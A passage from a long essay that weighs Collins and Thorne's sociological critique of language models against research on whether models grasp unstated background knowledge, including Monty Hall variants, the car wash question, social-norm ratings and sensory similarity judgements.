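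Collins's later book *Artifictional Intelligence* extended the argument to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020), a review of the book, describes how Collins used Google Translate to put the cricket phrase "I field at short leg" into other languages and back. The phrase survived translation through Hindi or Afrikaans, whose speakers often play cricket, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg". Baum thought Collins was probably right about the limits of deep learning, but suspected that an advanced system could manage with less social interaction than Collins required. Baum's suspicion has held up better, since current models can edit the spell-checker sentence and translate the cricket phrase without having been raised in a society.

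In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) contrasts hand-written rules, which went out of date as society changed, with language models, which find the patterns that people have put into their writing. Collins calls learning from these patterns implicit supervision and considers it much closer than hand-written rules to the way people grow into a society.

Collins thinks models lack primary socialization, what a small child learns at home, mostly from speech. Parents, he says, give a child a stable world by calling the same thing by the same name every time. He speculates that the child gets her first idea of truth this way. A model starts with written language, which people learn only at school, and is trained on everyone's writing at once, including that of cranks and liars. To show that his argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, he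 imagines a conscious baby who can miraculously read and is given nothing but the internet. He thinks the baby would not form a stable world either.

This underestimates how much a model can learn by predicting disorderly text. A model that learns to tell writers apart can also tell a medical journal from a conspiracy website. Collins says developers teach it which to follow only later, in post-training, and he calls this socialization in retrospect.

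### Eight reasons to ignore a paper

Collins and Thorne take research science as their main case because little of the newest knowledge there has been written down. They asked panels of models two questions, one about vaccines and one about a game show. They base their claim about scientific judgement on what physicists do, and did not test it on models.

The evidence about physicists comes from a 2014 study. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that radically criticized the standard detectors, in which laser beams travel through a vacuum. The author was a physics professor at a university, and one physicist remarked that the paper was professionally done and clearly written. They nevertheless chose not to study it further. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins listed eight grounds:

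1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong, in ways they recognized without a stated rule.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had little record of scientific achievement.
7. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations.
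8. It looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity, a cause that physicists consider long exhausted.

Collins himself gave the reason about training, and the physicists reported the others. He and Thorne hold that scientists learn to make such judgements almost entirely within small groups of experts who trust one another, and mainly through speech. Text-trained models do not take part in these groups' conversations.

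They concede that a model might reach similar judgements from the written record, where work of this kind would be rare and seldom cited. But physicists would be uneasy about relying on such statistics, which would also exclude every radical new idea. One of the physicists mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Because Joseph Weber had earned their respect, physicists had also listened when he claimed that his own type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

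At least five of the eight grounds leave traces in writing, including the author's record and the pattern of citations. A model with access to a citation database could check some of them more thoroughly than a busy physicist. The sense of style and the decision to give a particular outsider a hearing are harder to recover from text. Researchers could test how much harder by asking models to judge the same paper, or several fringe papers mixed with unconventional ones that physicists took seriously. Collins and Thorne do not report such a test.

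In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked nearly 20 models a question of settled knowledge, whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them said no. Collins and Thorne attribute this to agreement in the scientific literature, corrections by the developers, or both. They plan to keep asking, to see whether the answers change if political pressure changes what people publish. The result shows that the models could report a consensus, but not how they would judge a paper at the edge of one.

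### Goats after the apocalypse

The other question is a variation on the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and offers to let her switch to B. She should switch, because the host's action doesn't change the one-third chance that the car is behind A, so the chance that it is behind B is now two-thirds.

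In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, so the contestant could see what was behind them. ChatGPT still recommended switching, for the usual reason. A year or so later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that online discussion of the glass doors had entered the training text, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

They therefore invented a version that nobody could have discussed. After an apocalypse, the few survivors play the game with a car in one box and goats in the other two. A contestant chooses box A, the host shows a goat in box C, and she must decide whether to switch to box B. A survivor might well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. In that case she should keep box A, which has a two-thirds chance of containing a goat.

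In late April 2025, all 20 models on the panel recommended switching to B. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only as part of the setting or to say it made no difference. Collins and Thorne also obtained answers from 14 people and rejected four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they got caught up in disputing the original puzzle. The other ten all considered that the goat might now be the better prize. Six advised keeping box A, one wanted the goat already visible in box C, and the others made the answer depend on what the contestant wanted. Two of the ten still got the odds wrong.

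The difference is striking even if all 14 people count, but the comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking them about the apocalypse, and anyone who has just heard the standard answer will suspect that the new detail is there for a reason. The models received only the altered question. The 20 models were also not independent of one another, since half were versions of ChatGPT or Gemini. A fairer test would give both groups the same introduction. Still, even without such a hint, people often notice an unstated change in what is worth having, and none of these models did.

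Collins and Thorne use the term overshadowing, taken from machine-learning research, for cases in which a model misses a change in a question because the usual answer is so familiar. Their examples come from Nikhil Anand's tests of GPT-4o. In Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shut in a box with a radioactive substance may or may not survive. Anand asked about a cat that was already dead when it went in, and GPT-4o gave it a 50 percent chance of being alive. He also adapted a puzzle in which a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving one alone with another that it would eat. Anand's farmer had only the goat and could take it straight across, but GPT-4o added extra trips. Overshadowing may also be why some models have told people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to a nearby car wash.

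The models failed to use relevant knowledge in a setting that resembled a famous puzzle. GPT-4o would hardly have said that dead cats come back to life if someone had asked it directly, so these failures don't show that the models lacked the knowledge. This matters for the comparison with Habermas because a background is supposed to operate without anyone having to ask for it.

### Proofs that nobody had written

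Collins and Thorne generalize from the puzzles, arguing that models seem to grow cleverer only because people keep writing down the solutions. At one point they write that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that the written record does not discuss. Elsewhere they are more careful, accepting that better designs and training methods can improve models and claiming only that a certain class of sudden improvements comes from what people have written or from developers' corrections.

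One of Collins and Thorne's own examples counts against the stronger version of their argument. Once ChatGPT could handle the glass doors, Collins made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way in, so that the contestant could tell where they had gone. ChatGPT answered perfectly. It seems unlikely that anyone had published this variation, and they admit that they do not know how ChatGPT solved it.

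They also predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication. Success would be only weak evidence for their explanation, because people who think models have become better at reasoning expect the same result. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to keep inventing puzzles, leave them unpublished, and see whether newer models do better on them at the first attempt.

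Research mathematics comes close to that test. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked, AI-produced proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), the committee also said that the earlier human work the proof rests on had not received proper credit. The AI therefore built on what people had written, as mathematicians do. But no one had written the proof itself, so the system cannot have learned it from existing text. This refutes the claim that models fail whenever the answer has not already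 been written down.

Collins and Thorne have a partial reply in their account of "hypernormal" fields, where researchers agree so completely about procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, and they expect computers to contribute to such fields. Mathematics fits in one respect, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof. But they also say that hypernormal work is limited by time and resources, not by any need for creativity, which is an odd description of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They write that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. If the computers' success is the only evidence that a field is hypernormal, no success could count against their claim.

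None of this affects their claim about unwritten judgement. Mathematics is unusually codified. Its rules of inference are in textbooks, and a correct proof is correct whether or not anyone has heard of its author. A physicist deciding whether a strange paper deserves a week of her time has no such rules to follow. The checking program also could not decide who deserved credit for the earlier work, so people who knew the field had to do it.

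### If models learned from speech

Speech-recognition systems can already turn conversation into text, so developers could train models on far more of it. Collins and Thorne think this has real potential. They imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn what Collins learned there. But they say that even Collins lacked the general apprenticeship in physics that the others had before they specialized, and that a model would lack it too. People learn from speech first at home, then at school and finally in a profession, and Collins and Thorne doubt that random recordings could replace this sequence. They also consider such training dangerous, because groups of scientists control who may join their discussions, and no one could control an enormous, constantly growing mass of recorded speech in a similar way.

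But more speech would not necessarily provide what they think is missing. Podcasts and lectures are speech, but anyone can hear them. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of conversation, even though these are written. Models lack these exchanges mostly because they are private. A laboratory that gave a model its messages and recordings of its meetings would supply much of what the physicists' public papers leave out, including why they had stopped reading a certain journal. With the TEA laser, a recording might preserve a passing remark about where to put the capacitor, but it would miss the arrangement that everyone in the room could see and nobody mentioned.

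Immersion, for Collins, also involves speaking. He holds that people become fluent by speaking, and that an individual can propose a new word or mannerism but only the community decides whether it catches on. An artificial member would have to make proposals, judge their chances and accept the community's decision. A model trained on recordings would learn how a group had treated other people's suggestions, but to learn how the group treated suggestions it made itself, it would have to take part in the conversation and retain what it learned.

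## Do models know what people leave unsaid?

The first of the five questions is whether a model that has never taken part in a community's talk has still picked up what the speakers took for granted. This is hard to study because people rarely mention these convictions and often don't notice them. In the 1960s the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel brought some of them into view by having his students violate them, in what sociologists now call breaching experiments. When an acquaintance told one student that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She was briefly stunned and then hostile, since there was nothing to explain. Other students spent up to an hour at home behaving like polite lodgers, and their families demanded to know what was wrong with them, although nobody in these households had ever said that a son may open the refrigerator without asking.

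A chatbot usually just answers a silly question, so researchers instead test models by describing an ordinary situation in which the right answer depends on something unstated. They then check whether the model supplies it.

### Murder and breathing

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) shows that, because people leave out the obvious, how often something appears in text can differ greatly from how common it is in life. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned people's eyes roughly 390 times as often as their spleens. They mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely as a plane to crash per mile travelled.

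Gordon and Van Durme called this mismatch reporting bias and gave two reasons for it. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers try to say as much as their hearers need and no more, so nobody describes a stranger as a man with two legs. The other is that people write about what interests them. Hand-built systems have the problem too. According to its founder, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone from that time in its knowledge base was.

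A program that judges how common something is by counting mentions will therefore make serious errors. But text contains indirect signs of what people find too obvious to say. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows what the speaker expected, and "I hadn't slept in days" shows how often people normally sleep. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that programs should look for such sentences. A network trained on prediction can use these signs without anyone searching for them, just as it can learn from stories that cups fall.

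They were less hopeful about knowledge that people acquire before they can talk, by moving around in the world. Examples include the facts that nobody can grab something out of reach and that an object can't be in two places at once. Writers depend on such facts in nearly every sentence but rarely have a reason to hint at them.

More text of the same kind may not help with this. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) consider the problem solved for text alone, thanks to large collections of commonsense facts that researchers compiled for the purpose, and study models that learn from captioned pictures instead. People who caption a photograph seldom say where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1 percent of the roughly two billion captions in one collection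 described spatial relations.

They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, varying the model's size and the amount of training data. Larger versions were no better at spatial relations or at telling before from after. They improved at counting, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The models did worse than chance on negation because they ignored the word "not" and chose the caption that named something visible in the picture. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that speakers of many languages leave out much the same things.

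Asking people for the missing information worked much better. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a widely used collection, two captions in 100 contained a negation and two contained information about time. When the researchers asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. But when they asked only for counts and positions, people wrote few negations and almost nothing about time. Someone has to notice each kind of omission before asking people to correct it, which is a practical version of Searle's point that there are always further assumptions to state.

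The finding about scale concerns an older type of model, and captions are an unfavourable case because they usually stand alone, whereas in a story an unstated fact can affect what happens later. Commercial models from 2024 did well on most of these tests but still had difficulty with negation. Their developers had not disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether size or deliberately collected examples explains their performance.

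### Reading in church

Manners are another part of the background that people seldom write down as rules. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 555 scenarios, which pair 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, singing and talking on the phone, with 15 settings, such as a lift, a job interview and a family dinner. The researchers had 555 people in the United States each rate 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating for every scenario.

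The model's estimates were off from the group's average by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 people were further off. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it still came closer than 553 of the people. Three models from later in 2025, also rounded, came closer than 96 to 99 percent of the participants.

The comparison favours the models because they estimated the average rating, while the participants said how appropriate each behaviour seemed to them. A woman who rates singing on a bus at 7 when the average is 3 may know that most people dislike it. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly reflect a shared standard rather than personal taste. This is plausible but only partly answers the objection, and they acknowledge that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too. The models' estimates were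 also averages of five attempts, which removes some random error. So the result shows that models know roughly what Americans would think of hundreds of combinations that few people can ever have discussed, but it doesn't establish that they know manners better than nearly everyone.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 gave reading in church a 2.7, while people gave it a 6.4, probably because they were thinking of hymn books and scripture. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, while people rated it 4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of mumbling as the considerate way to speak during a film, whereas the models' ratings reflected the word's usual negative associations. The researchers infer that some social understanding may need more than patterns in text. But the models may instead have interpreted a very short phrase too literally.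 Describing the scene in a full sentence would help to distinguish these explanations, since a model that has learned about hymn books should then rate reading in church higher.

The study only asked models directly about norms in one country. It shows what they can report when asked, but not whether they draw on those norms when nobody has raised the subject, as a shared background requires.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

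In February 2026 a question about washing a car became the best-known test of whether models know what people leave unsaid. A user who wants to wash his car writes, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" He should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some commenters connected it with the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a program to work out which unstated facts matter. That problem is close to the regress that Dreyfus described.

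Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service, reports a larger test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". He then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right on all ten runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right on some runs, and 33 never were.

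The explanations are more informative than the totals. Most of the wrong ones were that walking a short distance saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it, although the car would have been left behind. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving in its single run, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food uses energy, so driving pollutes less. When Wunderlich repeated the question, Sonar gave the same argument ten times and concluded each time that the user should walk.

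The survey company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and only 71.5 percent chose "drive". GPT-5 did about as well, with seven right answers out of ten. Critics have called the wording ambiguous because it leaves out where the car is. Some of the people who chose "walk" may have imagined that the car was already at the car wash, while others probably tapped a button without thinking. Rapidata didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell these groups apart.

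Opper also has an interest in the result, because it sells tools for supplying models with extra context, which Wunderlich recommends as a remedy. He is inconsistent about what the failures mean. He writes that the right answer is inaccessible to the 33 models that never gave it, but later that a lack of capability isn't why models fail. Ten identical runs can't show which is right, since a model would also fail all ten if it knew the car must be there but always gave more weight to the distance.

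### A gift card from the car wash

A correct answer can also be misleading. A model may answer "drive" because it accounts for the car having to be at the car wash, or because it favors driving for any errand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, distinguish these cases by also asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that accounts for where the car must be should answer "walk", while one that favors driving for any errand will still answer "drive".

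They wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices along these lines. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden constraint and reverses the sensible answer, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged every version, and they kept a pair only if at least four agreed on each answer. This largely deals with the complaint about ambiguity. Ten models then answered each version seven times. The main measure is how much more often a model chooses the action the constraint calls for when the constraint applies than when it doesn't. A score of 0 means the constraint makes no difference to the model's choices, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives results for four of the models and the human raters.

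| | Chose that action when the constraint applied | Chose it when the constraint was absent | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in nearly a fifth of its answers to the versions without one, it acted as if there were one. All ten models made this error more often than they missed a constraint. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the raters' score, which is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the pairs.

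Models still missed one kind of constraint fairly often, namely that an object has to be where the work on it happens. They chose correctly in 73 percent of these cases, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46 percent of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven models with publicly available weights favoured walking or driving at different distances. The score was the log probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", so a positive score means "walk" was more probable. They tested 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

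Every model's score for the car wash fell with distance, much as it did for the coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. If that need had decided the answer, the score would have been well below zero and about the same at every distance. Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

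The models had to answer immediately in this part of the study, so it shows their first inclination, not what they would conclude after reasoning. Still, it rules out the simplest version of the claim that they don't know the car has to be there. If the constraint had not affected their answers, the two curves would have coincided. But the models weighed the constraint against the distance, when it should have made the distance irrelevant.

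### Missing or not used

The most direct way to find out whether a model lacks a piece of background is to ask about it separately. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, as part of a test with 1,145 questions. Each question asks for help with a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water, and includes numbers that encourage a calculation. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized the problem and declined to go along with the plan 54.8 percent of the time. Eight of the 12 did so less than 30 percent of the time. The more numbers a question contained, the worse the models did. These results are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed them.

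In many failures the model mentioned the problem and then helped with the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues retested four of the models on these cases. When they pointed out the problem, or asked about the fact without the plan, more than 90 percent of the failures became correct answers. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but the question's framing had suppressed it.

The experiment supports this conclusion for only some of the failures. The models had already mentioned the problem in every case that Wu and colleagues asked about again, so it is unsurprising that they knew about it. In the more interesting failures, the model did the whole calculation without any sign of noticing the problem. These made up 29 to 60 percent of answers, depending on the model, and Wu and colleagues did not ask about them again. Pointing out the problem also gives away the answer, so the question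 about the fact alone is the better test.

Better evidence comes from the car wash question itself. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's paper, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 general instructions for structured reasoning. With only these instructions, the model answered "drive" in all 100 trials of a verification run, and each time mentioned that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts, of the kind companies use in their products, the model gave no correct answers with one and six with the other in 20 trials. General advice on how to reason can't have taught the model where cars get washed. It must have known this already and failed to use it when the prompt contained a lot of other material. Only two of the six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there, while five of the wrong or unclear ones did.

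Wu and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction made models notice more of the traps. But they, like Jo in the follow-up, used only the version of the question in which the constraint applies, which can't show whether a model has become better at recognizing when caution is needed or just more cautious. When Li and colleagues told four models to reason step by step, list preconditions or break the goal into parts, only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction clearly improved the score on the paired questions, by 0.04. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable left its performance on the constrained versions almost unchanged, but it also made the model find constraints where there were none, and its score fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

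None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026. The best recent evidence on easy questions comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November. It has 544 questions that are simple for people, arranged in families of four close variants. Each family began with a question that at least one of five strong models had got wrong. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86 percent. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

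These figures fit occasional slips better than missing knowledge. A model that lacked the knowledge for a family of questions should fail all of them every time, but each of the five best models, given four tries, got at least one answer right in every family. If a model had a 97 percent chance of success on each of four independent tries, it would succeed on all four about 89 percent of the time, so slips could account for most of the drop. However, the exam mainly tests other abilities. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and only 16 of the 544 questions test common sense about the physical world.

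SimpleBench is more relevant here. It has more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning, many of them trick questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent and Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent, but a gap of two points means little with so few people. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out the statement on their site that people outperform every model.

Gross ignorance is the less likely explanation for most lapses, based on the evidence so far. The shared errors about mumbling and reading in church are the most likely to reflect missing background, because the researchers asked about those norms directly and several models still got them wrong. In the car wash case, by contrast, models often supply the missing fact under slightly different conditions, and that fact affects their answers even when the answers are wrong.

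Reporting bias could connect the two explanations. People often write about whether a distance is short enough to walk, but they have almost no reason to write that a car at home is not at the car wash. A model trained on their writing could therefore learn both facts but become much more likely to respond to the first. This would explain why models have the most trouble with constraints about where an object is, which resemble the facts that Gordon and Van Durme thought people learn by moving around and hardly ever state. This is a conjecture, because nobody has shown that the models' errors correlate with how often people write about each kind of constraint.

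It also doesn't explain why models act on constraints that are absent. Someone who knows how to wash a car also knows that buying a gift card doesn't require one, and she doesn't have to suppress a thought about the car to know this. In Li and colleagues' tests, the models usually got such cases right too, but all ten acted on absent constraints more often than the human raters did.

More than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents also chose "walk", which suggests that people lapse too. Hardly anyone would conclude that they don't know how a car wash works. A man who gave that answer and then walked to the car wash would realize his mistake within a minute or so, when he arrived without his car. A chatbot that gives the same advice receives no correction unless the user comes back and complains.

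## Can know-how be had without a body?

A woman who washes her car by hand draws on three kinds of knowledge. She knows facts about the job, such as that soapy paint is slippery. She can judge which sensations are alike, so wet wax reminds her of soap rather than sand. She also has the skill to do the job, which includes pressing hard enough to shift the dirt without scratching the paint. Dreyfus held that people build their understanding on skills like this one, and that they have such skills because they have bodies and needs. But a model could learn the facts from text, and perhaps the judgements, without being able to wash a car, so each kind of knowledge needs its own evidence.

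Some know-how clearly doesn't require a body. A model that repairs programs has a practical ability. However, programs are text, and people have written a great deal about how to fix them. Skilled movement is a harder test, because writers usually mention what someone did but not how she moved her hands to do it.

### What people smell, touch and do

Psychologists have collected people's ratings of thousands of words. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture the things they name are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked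 four models the same questions about roughly 4,400 words that appear in both collections.

When the researchers asked a model how strongly it experienced something through a sense or a movement, it answered that it had no body. They asked instead how strongly people experience it that way. The revised ratings test a model's factual knowledge of people's bodily lives, and a model could do well on them without anything like a sense of smell.

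Xu and colleagues tested whether models agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence of this.

| Type of question | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of picturing and similar qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 had any success on the senses or on movement. On sight, touch and actions of the hand and arm, it agreed with individuals somewhat better than they agreed with one another. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that estimates the average opinion will often be closer to any one person's view than someone with unusual opinions would be.

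Xu and colleagues also checked whether models give similar ratings to words that people rate alike, such as "pasta" and "noodles". They measured this with a correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Both companies' models matched people less closely on movement than on emotion and similar qualities. The correlation was about 0.21 lower for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 0.23 lower for Google's PaLM and Gemini. On the senses, it was also about 0.23 lower for Google's models, but only about 0.02 lower for OpenAI's.

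Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' difficulty with movement. People may seldom describe movements, which would be another case of reporting bias, or concepts of movement may depend more on having moved. Their results don't show which explanation is right, because the models had no bodies and their training text would also have contained few descriptions of movement.

They then compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which they count as trained on images as well as text, with the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Ratings improved most for the qualities most closely related to sight, including how easy a thing is to picture and how strongly people experience it by touch. How closely a quality was related to sight accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Training on images may have helped,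 but the companies also changed much else between these models and published few details.

The four models date from 2023, and later work makes the gap look less fixed. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The match between its pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

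A model cannot directly infer how people would rate one word from their rating of another. To do well on new words, the model must have relied on what it had already learned about them, so much of the relevant information was probably there before the extra training. But training on multiple-choice questions about the senses helped it little with the ratings, so the rating examples may have helped partly by teaching it how people use the scale.

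When people list the properties of an abstract noun, they also often mention sensations, feelings and social situations without being asked about them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments of this kind with 21 models and reports a large and consistent gap between models and people. It also finds features related to bodily and social experience inside Google's Gemma models. As with the car wash, models may have knowledge that they use only when the question calls for it.

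### Notes an octave apart

Similarity judgements are a better test than general facts of how much sensory familiarity can come from text, because people rarely write down how similar two particular tones sound. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as the frequencies of two tones or the computer codes for two colours. They asked the models to rate how similar each pair was and compared the ratings with people's.

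The correlations were high for pitch (0.92), loudness (0.89) and colour (0.84), and lower for spoken consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42), the quality that makes a violin and a flute sound different on the same note. The figure for consonants is close to the level of agreement among people, since the ratings of two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.63. Marjieh and colleagues had collected the human data on pitch and consonants themselves, so the models can't have memorized them.

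Western listeners tend to hear notes an octave apart, where one frequency is double the other, as especially similar. The models' ratings showed the same effect. Marjieh and colleagues then shifted the frequencies slightly away from standard notes, in case the models were relying on tables of notes. The correlations stayed as high as before.

Still, a deaf physicist with a book on music theory could give many of the same answers. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. The experiment shows that a model can predict which tones people find alike, but not that the tones sound alike to the model. Predictions were also most successful where a few numbers, such as a frequency or a colour code, capture most of what people respond to. Taste and timbre are harder to reduce to numbers.

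The results for colour give a reason to doubt that images explain GPT-4's advantage. It beat the other models' average by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which it could hardly have learned about from images. Its judgements also matched people's about as well when it received only colour names (0.79) as when it received the colours themselves (0.77).

Some of what GPT-4 had learned about colour came from how particular communities talk. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 divided the blues in roughly the same way when it answered in Russian. It overused turquoise, which was its most frequent name for 46 of the 330 colour samples, compared with 15 for people. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly colours are associated with particular concepts also correlate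 strongly with people's ratings.

### Learning about colour without seeing

People born blind offer a test of whether someone can learn about a sense without having it. The English philosopher John Locke thought no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

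Blind people did worse on animals' colours than on their shapes, even though sighted people find colour easier to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour groups in a word or two and mostly used the same words, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied. This suggests that blind people don't learn what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues think that they instead infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More blind than sighted people thought that sharks have scales. Sharks do have them, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

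*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study by Kim and others on how people reason about colour. Only half of the blind participants named yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all of the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two stop signs to be the same colour more often than two books. They also made similar predictions about objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power. The blind participants were at no disadvantage here, since nobody had ever seen these objects.

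In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs, such as a fairy-tale book, whose many colours help to attract children, and an instruction manual, which doesn't need them. Individual blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. Both groups and GPT-4 gave more colours to objects whose colour serves a purpose.

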